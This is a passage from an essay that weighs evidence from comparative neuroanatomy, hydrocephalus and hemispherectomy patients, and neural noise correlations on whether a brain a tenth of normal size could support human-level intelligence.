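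The clearest cases involve particular organs rather than body size in general. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that elephants have such a large cerebellum partly because of the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle. In worker honeybees, about 430,000 of the brain's 810,000 neurons are in the lobes that process vision, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. So sensory tissue can make up much of a brain without explaining why larger animals have larger brains.

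Brains may also grow with bodies simply because the same conditions make both grow. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* reports an experiment in which crowding tilapia reduced their body size, brain mass and number of neurons. Among fish raised under the same conditions, however, larger individuals didn't have larger brains with more neurons. They would be expected to if each extra gram of body needed extra neurons to run it.

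A more direct test compares species with brains of the same size but bodies of different sizes. If larger bodies take up more brain tissue, the smaller-bodied species should be more intelligent, and the quotient should predict intelligence better than brain size alone does. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes evidence that absolute brain size is the better predictor among primates. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a similar result for self-control tests in mammals and birds. But Changizi compiled mid-twentieth-century records of animal behaviour and found that the number of behaviours in a mammal's repertoire follows relative brain size, not absolute size. Problem-solving tests are closer to intellectual work than a count of behaviours is, so the evidence leans towards larger bodies taking up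 little extra brain tissue, at least among primates.

Changizi nevertheless drew an encouraging lesson for artificial intelligence. In 2010 IBM was working on an artificial brain on the scale of a cat's, and Changizi objected that cat-sized brains are for cat-sized bodies. In a longer version for Science 2.0, he points out that the ratio of brain to body can be raised by either enlarging the brain or shrinking the body it serves. Shrinking the body would avoid the wiring problems of large brains. Changizi admits that nobody knows which mechanisms make brains grow with bodies, or what would count as an artificial brain's body.

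The possible saving depends heavily on the animal. A cat's quotient is 1.1, so its baseline is about 91% of its brain. If that whole baseline went to the body's upkeep, a cat without a body would need only about a tenth of its brain tissue. A person's baseline is 14% of the brain, so Changizi's argument is much weaker for a human-sized brain than for the cat-sized one that prompted it.

### Neurons per gram

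Large brains often contain fewer neurons than their mass suggests, which is part of the reason they don't make animals more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared 41 mammal species and found that the mass of the cortex in primates grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.087. In the other mammals they examined, the power is 1.688, because the average neuron gets much larger as the number of neurons rises. Ten times as many neurons therefore takes about 12 times the cortical mass in a primate and 49 times in another mammal. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain.

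This largely explains the elephant. Only about 6 billion of its neurons are outside the cerebellum, so its cortex has less than half as many as a human's, despite being much heavier. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with how fast they work, correlates tightly with intelligence across species.

Counting neurons doesn't remove the effect of body size, though. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, argue that neuron numbers evolve in step with body mass in birds and mammals. A high count in a large animal therefore needn't indicate exceptional cognitive ability. If neurons are what matter for intelligence, larger animals seem to have many that add little to it.

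The primate rule suggests that discarding tissue with few neurons wouldn't shrink a human brain much. Human neurons are already densely packed, and a primate cortex with a tenth of the mass would have only about 12% of the neurons. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* gives chimpanzees 22 billion neurons, about a quarter of the human total. A tenth of the human total would be less than half the chimpanzee count. Chimpanzees don't reach human-level intelligence, but their brains also evolved for a different life, and they don't grow up with human language and teaching. A quarter of the neurons therefore isn't enough in a chimpanzee's arrangement, but another arrangement might do better.

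### Crows, parrots and smaller brains

Birds provide the best evidence that arrangement matters. *Bird brains* describes counts showing that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. They also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain, where birds do most of their learning and problem-solving. The need to stay light enough to fly may have favoured small, closely packed neurons.

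The crow family does well on many tests that researchers associate with intelligence. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists making new tools, planning for future needs, reasoning about causes and recognising oneself in a mirror. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that New Caledonian crows, jackdaws and ravens match great apes on tests of motor self-control. In a typical test, food sits inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. Ravens also keep track of what other ravens can get at, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares them with great apes on a wider set of tasks. Outside the crow family, African grey parrots can identify shapes and count.

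A grey parrot has 1.57 billion neurons, about 7% of a chimpanzee's total, and a raven has roughly 2 billion. On these tests, a brain with about a tenth of the neurons performs about as well. This is the closest natural example of the claimed reduction, but three things weaken the comparison. First, most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, so the gap between the forebrains is smaller than the gap between the totals. Second, equal scores on tests that both species can pass don't show equal ability on harder ones. Third, the comparison is between birds and apes, so it shows that ape-level performance on some tasks needs fewer neurons than apes have, but not whether a similar reduction is possible at the human level.

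Brains much smaller than a human's can produce complicated behaviour. The smallest parasitic wasps have about 10,000 brain cells or fewer, yet they fly, mate and search for hosts. The spider researcher William Eberhard compared orb-weaving spiders whose weights differ by a factor of about 600,000 and found that the tiny ones made no more mistakes in their webs than the large ones. In Scientific American's *The Genius of Pinheads*, the bee researcher Lars Chittka says that nobody has yet discovered a task that requires a large brain.

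Chittka's remark is hard to accept for the abilities at issue here, since no small-brained animal proves theorems or holds a conversation. A web is complicated, but it is a single product that evolution has had a very long time to refine, so building one doesn't show that a spider could learn something unrelated. Extra brain tissue does seem to help with learning, even in insects. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* reports that bees with larger brains tended to learn better.

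### Small-brained hominins

Extinct relatives of modern humans are closer to the target than birds are. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. Cofran and colleagues put its brain at 465 to 610 millilitres, or about as many grams, which is a third to two-fifths of the modern human size. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain, at a little over 400 millilitres.

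The case for sophisticated behaviour in *Homo naledi* rests largely on where its bones were found. Researchers discovered them in completely dark chambers 30 metres underground, and argue that *H. naledi* repeatedly carried its dead there. Some also argue that it buried them in pits, which would be the earliest known burials. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* concludes that such behaviour isn't limited to large-brained species. The shape of the hand bones also suggests that *H. naledi* regularly used stone tools, although nobody has found a clear stone-tool tradition in the cave.

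Other specialists dispute the burials, and the anatomy is ambiguous too. Casts of the inside of the skull show that a frontal region humans use for language and toolmaking looks more like a modern human's than an ape's. Cofran and colleagues favour the view that this reflects a change in brain organisation, but acknowledge that this shape could come from how the frontal lobe sits above the eye sockets. They also note that many animals respond to their dead in some way, so mortuary behaviour alone would be weak evidence of a human-like mind.

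The main evidence of how *Homo floresiensis* behaved is stone tools from the cave where its bones were found. Toolmaking shows planning and manual skill, but not language or abstract reasoning.

Even on the most generous reading, these species don't come close to testing the claim. A tenth of a human brain is about 140 grams, and the *Homo floresiensis* brain was three times that. If *Homo floresiensis* did have human-level intelligence, the fossils would be evidence that about 30% of a human brain is enough for a whole person, including control of the body. That would still be remarkable, because it would mean that a gorilla-sized brain can be enough if it is organised in the right way.

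### Brain volume and test scores in living people

Among living people, those with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The best single estimate comes from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) combined four tests of reasoning, speed and mental flexibility into one general score. After correction for age and sex, the correlation between this score and total brain volume was 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300), so brain volume accounts for under 8% of the variation in scores.

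The correlation between brain size and intelligence is also positive and modest in other large samples. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found that the size of the correlation depends partly on how researchers combine the studies. *Brain maps of general cognitive function* found an association of 0.178 for cortex volume. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* found in nearly 39,000 people that some measures of the brain's wiring are associated with test scores about as strongly as brain size is. Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, but there is little or no difference in average intelligence.

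The correlation between brain size and intelligence in people covers a narrow range of sizes, so it doesn't show that a much smaller brain would be enough. Brain volume in Cox and colleagues' sample averaged 1,168 millilitres with a standard deviation of 111, which puts about 95% of people within a fifth of the average. A brain a tenth of the average size would be 117 millilitres, about 9.5 standard deviations below the average. The researchers excluded anyone more than four standard deviations from the average, so the sample contains no brains smaller than about 720 millilitres.

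The line relating brain volume to test scores fails badly outside the normal human range. A correlation of 0.276 means that each standard deviation of brain volume goes with 0.276 standard deviations of test score. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, extending the line gives a score of about 61 for a 117-millilitre brain and about 75 for a 500-millilitre brain. Gorillas have brains of around 500 millilitres, but they can't take an IQ test. Somewhere below the normal range, size or organisation must begin to matter much more than the line implies.

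The correlation also comes from comparing complete brains. A person whose brain is 10% smaller than average still has all the usual areas and connections, just slightly less of each. Cutting nine-tenths of the brain would mean either removing whole areas or making all of them tiny, and the difference between two healthy adults is weak evidence about the effects of either.

### Why evolution would keep tissue that isn't needed

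Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which is the basis of an evolutionary objection to the idea that a tenth of the brain could be enough. The human brain takes about a fifth of the body's resting energy, and a newborn's takes 65%. Cofran and colleagues cite an estimate that apes with brains above about 700 grams would need more food for their young than a mother could provide alone. If a tenth of the brain could do the same work, individuals with smaller brains would have needed less food and raised more children, and selection should have shrunk the brain long ago.

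There is evidence that selection responds to the demands of a large brain. Montúfar and colleagues cite a comparison in which migrating birds, which have to carry and fuel their brains over long distances, had smaller brains than their resident relatives. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that large brains could evolve only where parents fed their young for long enough to support brain growth. Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size on the branch leading to humans changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. It is hard to see why selection would have favored such growth, despite these demands, if the new tissue did nothing.

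The objection is strong against the idea that most of the brain is idle, but weaker against the claim about intellectual work, because selection favours survival and reproduction. It can favour tissue that helps someone throw accurately, recognise a face in poor light or recover from a head injury, even if that tissue doesn't make them better at mathematics. Selection can also keep adding tissue for very small improvements, as long as each one is worth the extra food, so most of an ability might come from a small part of the tissue. The human expansion limits this reply, though, because the species with the most developed language and reasoning is also the one whose brain grew so quickly.

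Another reply is that evolution had to build brains from slow, unreliable parts. Neurons produce spikes by opening protein gates called ion channels, which also open and close at random because of heat, so a neuron needs many channels acting together to get a dependable signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that fibres become too noisy to use at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and told Scientific American that those in the cortex are already close to the limit. Wider fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Some of the brain's tissue may therefore compensate for problems that a computer doesn't have. Transistors also get noisy when they are small enough, but they switch far faster than neurons do. This is a reason to expect a gain from better hardware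 or methods, but not to think that a person could lose nine-tenths of their neurons.

Selection also works by modifying existing animals, so it can miss a better design if the steps towards it are harmful. Differences in neuron density suggest this has happened. Rodents never evolved the primate way of adding neurons without making each one much larger, and primates never reached the neuron density of parrots and crows. A brain with human abilities and neurons packed as densely as a bird's would be lighter than ours.

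The circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, even though their brains look very different. Roth argues that when separate lineages arrive at the same design, there may be little left to improve. But all of these brains are made of neurons, so their similarity is much weaker evidence about the best design for a chip than about the best design for neurons.

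## What people with missing or compressed brain tissue can do

Some illnesses and operations remove or compress large parts of a person's brain, and psychologists can test what the person can still do. These cases bear more directly on the question than comparisons between species or between healthy adults, which can't show what a person could do with far less brain tissue. Shiller's remark about people with a single hemisphere rests on such cases. In the best-known case, which appears to directly support the one-tenth figure, a mathematics student supposedly had only a thin layer of brain lining a skull full of fluid.

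### Hydrocephalus

The brain has fluid-filled cavities called ventricles. In hydrocephalus, too much fluid collects in them, so they swell and press the surrounding tissue against the skull. The usual treatment is a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid into another part of the body.

The student was a patient of John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield who scanned hundreds of people with the condition. Lorber described the case to Roger Lewin, whose 1980 article in Science, *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, made it famous. The student had a first-class degree, an IQ of 126 and, in Lorber's words, "virtually no brain". Lorber estimated that the student had a millimetre or so of tissue between the ventricles and the brain's surface, where most people have about 4.5 centimetres.

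The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, doubts that a 1970s scanner could have shown a cortex one millimetre thick, since that was about the limit of its resolution. None of the scans of hydrocephalus he has seen show a uniformly thin cortex. A thickness of one millimetre also conflicts with Lorber's own later estimate of the size of the student's brain. A layer that thin lining a sphere of 1,400 millilitres, about the size of the space inside a skull, would have a volume of only 60 millilitres, roughly a tenth of his estimate.

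Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017), in *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, cite a 1983 book chapter by Lorber that gives the student's IQ as 130. They also cite Jackson and Lorber's *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (1984), which puts the student's brain volume at 56% of normal. A girl with an IQ of 123 had about 61%. The student's head was larger than average, so a thin wall of tissue could contain more than it seemed to. The estimates include some structures deep in the brain, so the hemispheres had shrunk further, but 56% is still far from a tenth. Some critics don't seem to know about this later estimate. The essayist Gwern objects that Lorber never published any data on these patients, and *“Is Your Brain Really Necessary?”, Revisited* (2015) says that the observations never appeared in a scientific journal.

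The Society for Psychical Research funded Nahm and colleagues' review, which mentions writers who doubt that the brain stores all of a person's memories. But the review's figures for these patients come from Lorber's publications, and those figures make the case look less mysterious.

They also explain why the student sought medical help. Lewin reported that a doctor had referred the student because of a slightly large head, but Hawks suspected that there must have been another reason. The student had in fact sought help at 20 for a hormonal problem that delayed physical maturity, and had occasional major seizures from the age of 23.

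Lorber's patients weren't a random sample either. Of the 687 people scanned, 16 were in the most severe group, with fluid apparently filling more than 90% of the skull. Half of these 16 had an IQ of at least 100. Selection could explain so few cases, although Hawks calls a similar statistic in Lewin's article mathematically implausible because only half of healthy people score above 100. Lorber drew attention to patients who were doing surprisingly well, which Hawks compares to studying car crashes through the people who escaped serious injury. Some of these patients might have scored even higher without the disease.

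We couldn't work out how many neurons a patient had lost even from an accurate brain volume. The grey matter of a normal cortex is two or three millimetres thick, and most of the 4.5 centimetres beneath the surface is white matter, which hydrocephalus damages most. Lewin's article described experiments on cats in which stretched nerve fibres shortened again once the pressure fell. The surviving cells may have resumed working, although the lost ones didn't grow back.

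Something similar seems to happen in babies. Nahm and colleagues report that Lorber followed 54 infants whose brain walls were no more than 10 millimetres thick. After treatment with shunts, scans of 21 of them showed no sign of hydrocephalus. One boy's brain wall was 3 millimetres thick at seven weeks, and at age ten he had an IQ of 135. The cortex makes almost no new neurons after birth, so most of his cortical neurons must have survived the compression.

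Compression does kill some cells. *Reduction of astrogliosis and microgliosis by cerebrospinal fluid shunting in experimental hydrocephalus* lists cell death, damaged connections and poor blood flow among its effects. Gwern notes that researchers have examined few, if any, high-functioning patients closely enough to measure the loss, and predicts that it would be much smaller than the scans suggest. That seems likely, but nobody has counted the cells these patients have lost.

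A second famous patient did have a published scan. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) described a 44-year-old man who came to hospital with mild weakness in one leg. Doctors had given him a shunt when he was six months old. His ventricles were enormous, yet he was married with two children and worked as a civil servant. Feuillet told New Scientist that the team hadn't measured his brain's volume, but that by eye it looked reduced by more than 50 to 75%.

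His IQ was 75, a score that about 95% of people exceed. That is 51 points below the score in Lorber's account, which some writers cite him as confirming. His case does show that someone with a badly distorted brain can hold a job and raise a family. Nahm and colleagues describe a better example of normal intelligence, a 44-year-old woman with giant hydrocephalus who had an IQ of 98, worked as an administrator and spoke seven languages. They do not report the volume of her brain.

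The third case often cited comes from a 2012 paper by de Oliveira and colleagues, which the journal later withdrew. According to the journal's *Retraction* (2016), the brain images hadn't come from the authors' laboratories, and the paper didn't properly credit their source. Nahm and colleagues add that the patient seems to have been the same man Feuillet's team already described.

Animal evidence has similar limits. *Life without a brain* (Ferris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-year-old rat with extreme hydrocephalus. Fluid had replaced much of its cortex, but it moved normally and did as well as other rats its age on tests of spatial memory. However, a laboratory rat has food, water and no predators, so its life demands less of it than life in the wild would.

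### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called anatomical hemispherectomy. More often today, they leave most of the hemisphere in place and cut its connections, which is called hemispherotomy. Patients keep the cerebellum and brainstem after either operation, so "half a brain" means one working half of the cortex.

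Hemispherectomy rarely makes thinking much worse. *Clinical outcomes of hemispherectomy for epilepsy in childhood and adolescence* (2003) reports on 33 children who had the operation in London, half of them before the age of four and a quarter. None lost language or declined significantly in cognitive ability, and four improved significantly. About half became free of seizures.

But many of these children were already far behind, and most stayed behind. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, tested patients about five years after surgery. They had results from both before and after the operation for 53 of them, and in 34 the IQ had changed by less than 15 points. The average score depended heavily on what had caused the seizures:

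| Cause of the seizures | Patients | Average IQ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that usually attacks one hemisphere | 37 | 73 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 78 |
| Cortical dysplasia, in which the cortex forms abnormally before birth | 27 | 37 |

All three groups had lost the use of one hemisphere, so the amount of missing tissue can't explain a 40-point difference. The health of the remaining hemisphere probably explains much of it, since whatever deforms one side before birth can also affect the other. Years of seizures also do damage. An average IQ in the 70s therefore underestimates what a healthy single hemisphere can do.

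Daily life after hemispherectomy is often difficult. For *Long‐term functional outcomes and their predictors after hemispherectomy in 115 children*, Moosa, Jehi and colleagues surveyed families about six years after surgery. Of the children, 83% walked without help and 70% spoke satisfactorily, but only 42% of those over six read satisfactorily. Five of the 81 school-age children attended an ordinary school without assistance, and five of the 24 adults had paid work. Children whose seizures returned did worse on every measure.

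Outcomes also varied widely in later studies. *Language after childhood hemispherectomy* (2021) pooled 17 studies with 205 patients. After surgery on the left side, which handles language in most people, average scores were more than 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on every language skill except understanding sentences. After surgery on the right side, average scores were about 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, equivalent to an IQ of 77 or 78. In *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, a report on a surgical technique, six patients (26%) had cognitive impairments too severe for any social integration, while two others had finished university.

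Some of the more encouraging reports define success generously. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a series in which all six patients regained a "normal" verbal IQ, defined as above 70. Hawks makes the same complaint about the older literature, where researchers could count a child as normal after allowing for a two-year delay.

Some people with one working hemisphere have average intelligence. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* tested three adults without a working right hemisphere. Their IQs averaged 94, compared with 99 for four healthy adults, and all had finished high school. A woman who had lost her left hemisphere scored in the same range. Hawks cites a girl who had her left hemisphere removed at seven and a half. She spent six weeks in a coma after the operation, but two years later her IQ was 98. She later earned As and Bs at school, with some help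 in mathematics.

People born with one hemisphere can do even better. One 14-year-old girl had no left hemisphere because an artery had closed before she was born. She started talking late, but by middle school her language scores were in the normal range and her word reading was exceptionally good. Her spatial, number and reasoning skills were average or above. Nahm and colleagues describe a 36-year-old man with almost no left hemisphere who worked in security and had trouble with fine movements of his right hand but not with language. Gwern takes the lack of reports of above-average intelligence after hemispherectomy as evidence against claims that brain damage can raise intelligence. The girl's case is consistent with this, and it shows that one hemisphere can support above-average reasoning.

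The effect on memory is less clear. Most patients, including adults, seem to keep memories from before the operation. Nahm and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that examined this directly, so the evidence is mostly remarks by surgeons. If patients do keep these memories, many must either be stored in both hemispheres or have moved out of the damaged one before surgery.

### A missing cerebellum or temporal lobe

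A few people are born with no cerebellum, or only small parts of one. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Her scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She hadn't spoken clearly until she was six or walked on her own until she was seven, and she was still unsteady on her feet. But she was married, had a daughter and could hold a conversation in slightly slurred speech.

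Other people with the condition range from mildly affected to severely disabled. Almost all have problems with movement, and many also have trouble with planning, speech or learning. These cases bear on the disagreement about whether the cerebellum does anything for thought besides saving time. The woman learned to speak late, which suggests that a growing brain learns more slowly without a cerebellum, but her later abilities suggest that the rest of the brain can eventually do much of what a cerebellum normally does. We can't tell from this whether she would have reasoned better with one, and very few patients have had detailed cognitive tests.

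A woman known to researchers as EG grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or soon after birth. This lobe, at the side of the head, normally contains much of the tissue used to understand language. Yet EG has an advanced degree, speaks Russian as a second language and scores in the normal range on language tests. Brain scans at MIT showed that her right hemisphere handles language. Her left frontal lobe is intact and responds when she does arithmetic, but unlike most people's, it doesn't respond to sentences. The frontal language area apparently needs a temporal language area on the same side to develop.

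People can also lose large parts of the right hemisphere without noticing. Nahm and colleagues mention a woman who lacked her right occipital and parietal lobes and part of her right temporal lobe. Doctors discovered this only when she had her first seizure at 30.

Losing the same structure on both sides is much more serious. In 1953 a surgeon treated 27-year-old Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. His IQ stayed above average, but for the rest of his life he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He could still reason and converse, but he couldn't have done any job that required remembering what happened the day before. A person's IQ score can therefore stay high after they lose an ability that intellectual work depends on.

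### Very small brains and missing hemispheres

In microcephaly the brain never grows to its usual size. Many people with the diagnosis have brains only moderately smaller than average, and some of them have normal intelligence. Inherited forms that mainly affect the cortex can leave an adult with a brain of about 400 grams, close to that of *Homo floresiensis*. The brain's overall layout is often fairly normal, and most of these people walk and learn at least some speech, but nearly all have an intellectual disability. The same mutations can also disturb how neurons form and where they settle, so small brain size may not be the only cause of the disability.

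In 1911 the anatomist Burt Wilder described a brain of about 680 grams, half the average, from a man of ordinary intelligence. He based his judgment of the man's intelligence on other people's memories, and the man had never taken an intelligence test.

People with hydranencephaly are missing far more brain tissue. Their cerebral hemispheres are almost entirely absent, usually because a loss of blood supply destroyed them before birth, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and cerebellum usually remain. Babies with the condition can seem normal for months, because the brainstem runs most of a newborn's behaviour, but after that the disability is profound. Of two patients in a 2000 study summarised by Gwern, one turned his head towards sounds and needed a feeding tube, and the other had no definite awareness of his surroundings. Most children die within a few years, although one patient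 lived to 19. Nahm and colleagues cite reports of more responsive children, some of whom could tell familiar things from unfamiliar ones, but nobody has reported anything close to normal thought in a person with the condition.

### Why the age at which tissue is lost matters

A large stroke in an adult's left hemisphere often causes aphasia, a loss of language that can last for life. EG and the 14-year-old girl lost at least as much tissue but have normal language, because they lost it before language had become established on one side of the brain. Children's brains form more connections than they will keep, then strengthen or discard them according to use. If the left hemisphere's language areas are missing from the start, the corresponding areas on the right are used for language instead. An adult's right hemisphere has been used for other functions for decades, and its connections are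 harder to change.

Hawks describes a study of six children aged 7 to 14 who had developed normal language for at least five years before their epilepsy began. All six then lost the left side of the cortex to surgery. Within 16 days they were better at telling speech sounds apart than shortly before the operation. After a year they understood speech at least as well as before, but they still had trouble naming things and spoke mostly in single words. So the right hemisphere can learn to understand language fairly late, but fluent speech is harder to recover.

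Reading shows the same pattern. A study in *Sample records for hemispherectomy*, a collection of abstracts, compared people whose left hemisphere was damaged before birth with people whose damage came later. With only the right hemisphere working, the first group could read single words about as well as people with dyslexia, and much better than the second group.

Good results in adults can be misleading, because the healthy hemisphere has often had many years to take over before the surgeon disconnects the other one. CURE Epilepsy's *Hemispherectomy in Adults and Adolescents* (2019) summarises a study of 47 patients who had the operation after the age of 16. In 87% of them, the original brain injury had happened before the age of ten.

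An earlier injury doesn't always lead to a better recovery. In Moosa and colleagues' survey, children who had surgery before anyone could judge their language were more likely to have poor language later, perhaps because their epilepsy was more severe. Movement recovers less well than language, and Hawks notes that everyone who has had a hemispherectomy has some paralysis on the opposite side of the body. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether a smaller brain could do intellectual work than about whether it could match the full range of human abilities.

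### Surviving abilities and the myth of the idle 90%

Brain tissue that a person can manage without may still have been doing work before it was lost. Gwern compares it to a spare kidney. People can live with one kidney, but in someone who has two, both filter blood. Similarly, a brain area can be in use in a healthy person and still be replaceable if another area has time to take over its function.

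When one hemisphere has to do the work of both, some abilities often suffer. Neuropsychologists call this crowding. The three adults in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* averaged 100 on verbal tests but only 84 on perceptual ones. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* found that people who had lost part of the visual cortex on one side in childhood recognised words normally but were worse with faces and objects. The paper's explanation is that word recognition mostly uses one hemisphere, whereas recognising faces and objects at a typical level requires both.

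Published studies may understate these impairments because the most disabled patients often can't take part. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* enrolled 34 hemispherotomy patients, nine of whom couldn't complete the brain scans. Patients also get more therapy and teaching than other children. Hawks argues that good outcomes may show what a smaller brain can do with unusual support, and that most patients have lasting difficulties even with that support.

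Cases like Lorber's student have helped sustain the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Hawks reports that the neuroscientist Barry Beyerstein traced the myth to New Thought, a self-improvement movement that arose in the United States after the Civil War. The self-help writer Dale Carnegie later spread it and attributed it to the psychologist William James. There is no record that Einstein said it, though many people attribute it to him.

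Damage almost anywhere in the brain causes some detectable problem, at least at first. If nine-tenths of the brain were idle, most strokes and head wounds would do no harm. Lennie's limit on how many cortical neurons can fire strongly at once doesn't mean the others are unnecessary, because a person who could use only the neurons active right now would lose nearly every ability. Those who think a tenth could be enough can accept that the whole brain is in use and still argue that a smaller system, organised differently from the start, could do enough of the same work.

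### The smallest brain known to support normal intelligence

One working hemisphere, together with the cerebellum and the structures beneath the cortex, is the smallest amount of tissue for which normal intelligence is well documented. Some people with hydrocephalus may have normal intelligence with less, but nobody has measured their surviving tissue well enough to say. By the regional figures for an average brain, removing one hemisphere's cortex and white matter would leave about 890 grams out of 1,508, or 59%. That is close to Jackson and Lorber's 56% for the student, even though the conditions are very different. A tenth of a brain is 140 grams, about a sixth of the 890 grams.

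The comparison depends on the measure, as it did for healthy brains. The table applies the regional shares to three kinds of loss. Real patients will differ from these figures, especially those whose remaining tissue grew to compensate.

| What is missing | Neurons left | Mass left | Synapses left | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex of one hemisphere | 91% | 59% | 52–56% | Anything from severe disability to normal intelligence |
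| Cerebellum | 20% | 90% | 92–99% | Unsteady movement, often with some cognitive problems |
| Cortex of both hemispheres | 81% | 18% | 4–12% | Profound disability |

Neuron count is a very poor guide to what a person can do. The woman in China had roughly a fifth of the usual number and lived a fairly ordinary family life, whereas a child with hydranencephaly can have four-fifths and never learn to speak. That child may also have about a tenth of the usual synapses, so a tenth of the brain isn't enough if it's the wrong tissue. This doesn't rule out a carefully chosen tenth, which would include cortex and leave out the cerebellum.

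Shiller gives reasons to think that a brain missing both the cerebellum and one hemisphere could support human-level intelligence, but there is no well-documented case of normal intelligence in anyone with both losses.

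## How much of the brain's tissue is redundant

Some people have average intelligence with only one working hemisphere, so other tissue must be able to do part of the missing side's work. To build a smaller system, an engineer would still need to know why the extra tissue is there. It might hold spare copies in case of damage, or average out the noise of unreliable cells. It might repeat one circuit in many places because the brain can't share what a single copy has learned. Or it might provide room for learning, which a system no longer needs once it is trained. A computer could do without some of this more easily than a brain. But leaving it out might reduce the number of cells, the storage or the operations, and reducing one doesn't by itself reduce the others.

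### Spare copies

Some computer memory stores each bit in three cells, so that a fault in one can't change the result. Byrnes uses this example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* to show that counting parts can overstate capacity, since such a chip holds only a third as many bits as it has cells. The brain has reasons to do something similar, because neurons die, the cortex grows almost no new ones, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. A machine with reliable chips and a backup on disk wouldn't need this protection.

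The brain can't have complete spare copies of everything, or strokes in the left hemisphere wouldn't leave so many adults without language. But neighbouring neurons could still do the same job, which would protect against the scattered deaths of single cells but not against a stroke. These neurons would also average out one another's noise, and researchers have measured how much that helps.

### Averaging over noisy neurons

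A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. If many neurons signal the same thing, their average is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose that N neurons each have noise with variance s², and that the noise in any two of them has correlation c. The variance of their average is then:

variance = s² × (1/N + c(N − 1)/N)

The typical error is the square root of this. The term 1/N comes from noise unique to each neuron, and it shrinks as the group grows. The term c(N − 1)/N comes from noise the neurons share, which averaging can't remove.

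If neurons' noise is independent (c = 0), cutting a group from 100 neurons to 10 raises the variance from 0.01s² to 0.1s², and the error grows by a factor of 3.2. If the noise is correlated with c = 0.1, the same cut raises the variance from 0.109s² to 0.19s², and the error grows by a factor of only about 1.3. At that correlation, cutting a larger group from 10,000 neurons to 1,000 increases the error by just 0.4%, so nine-tenths of the neurons would be almost entirely redundant.

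Measured correlations are often about this large. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) cite values of 0.15 to 0.20 for neighbouring neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to motion. At that level, averaging many neurons is at most two to three times more accurate than using one. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* reports a lower mean correlation of 0.099.

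But one value of the correlation c can't describe the whole cortex. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, analysed 22,705 pairs of neurons in anaesthetised cats. The correlation was lower for neurons that were further apart or responded to different features, and higher for neurons that fired faster. At c = 0.01, cutting 100 neurons to 10 makes the error 2.3 times larger, so how many neurons could be cut depends heavily on small correlations that are hard to measure.

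Some shared noise is unavoidable because the cortex receives its information from fewer cells than it contains. Each human optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, while the visual cortex has billions of neurons. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that noise in the input reaches the cortex looking exactly like signal, so adding cortical neurons can't average it away. The extra neurons may put the information into a more useful form, but they can't add to it.

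### How many neurons a visual task needs

The formula describes a plain average of identical neurons. A real brain could give more weight to the informative ones, or use some neurons to cancel noise in others. Researchers therefore record from many neurons at once and calculate how well the best weighted sum of their activity could distinguish two similar stimuli, usually measured by linear Fisher information. The smallest difference the sum can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of this information, so it doubles when the information falls to a quarter.

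Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, recorded from 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice. The mice watched striped patterns drift in one of eight directions. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys shared noise, information about direction grew in proportion to the number of neurons. In the real data it grew more slowly, and this curve fitted it well:

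information = 1 / (1/(aN) + 1/I)

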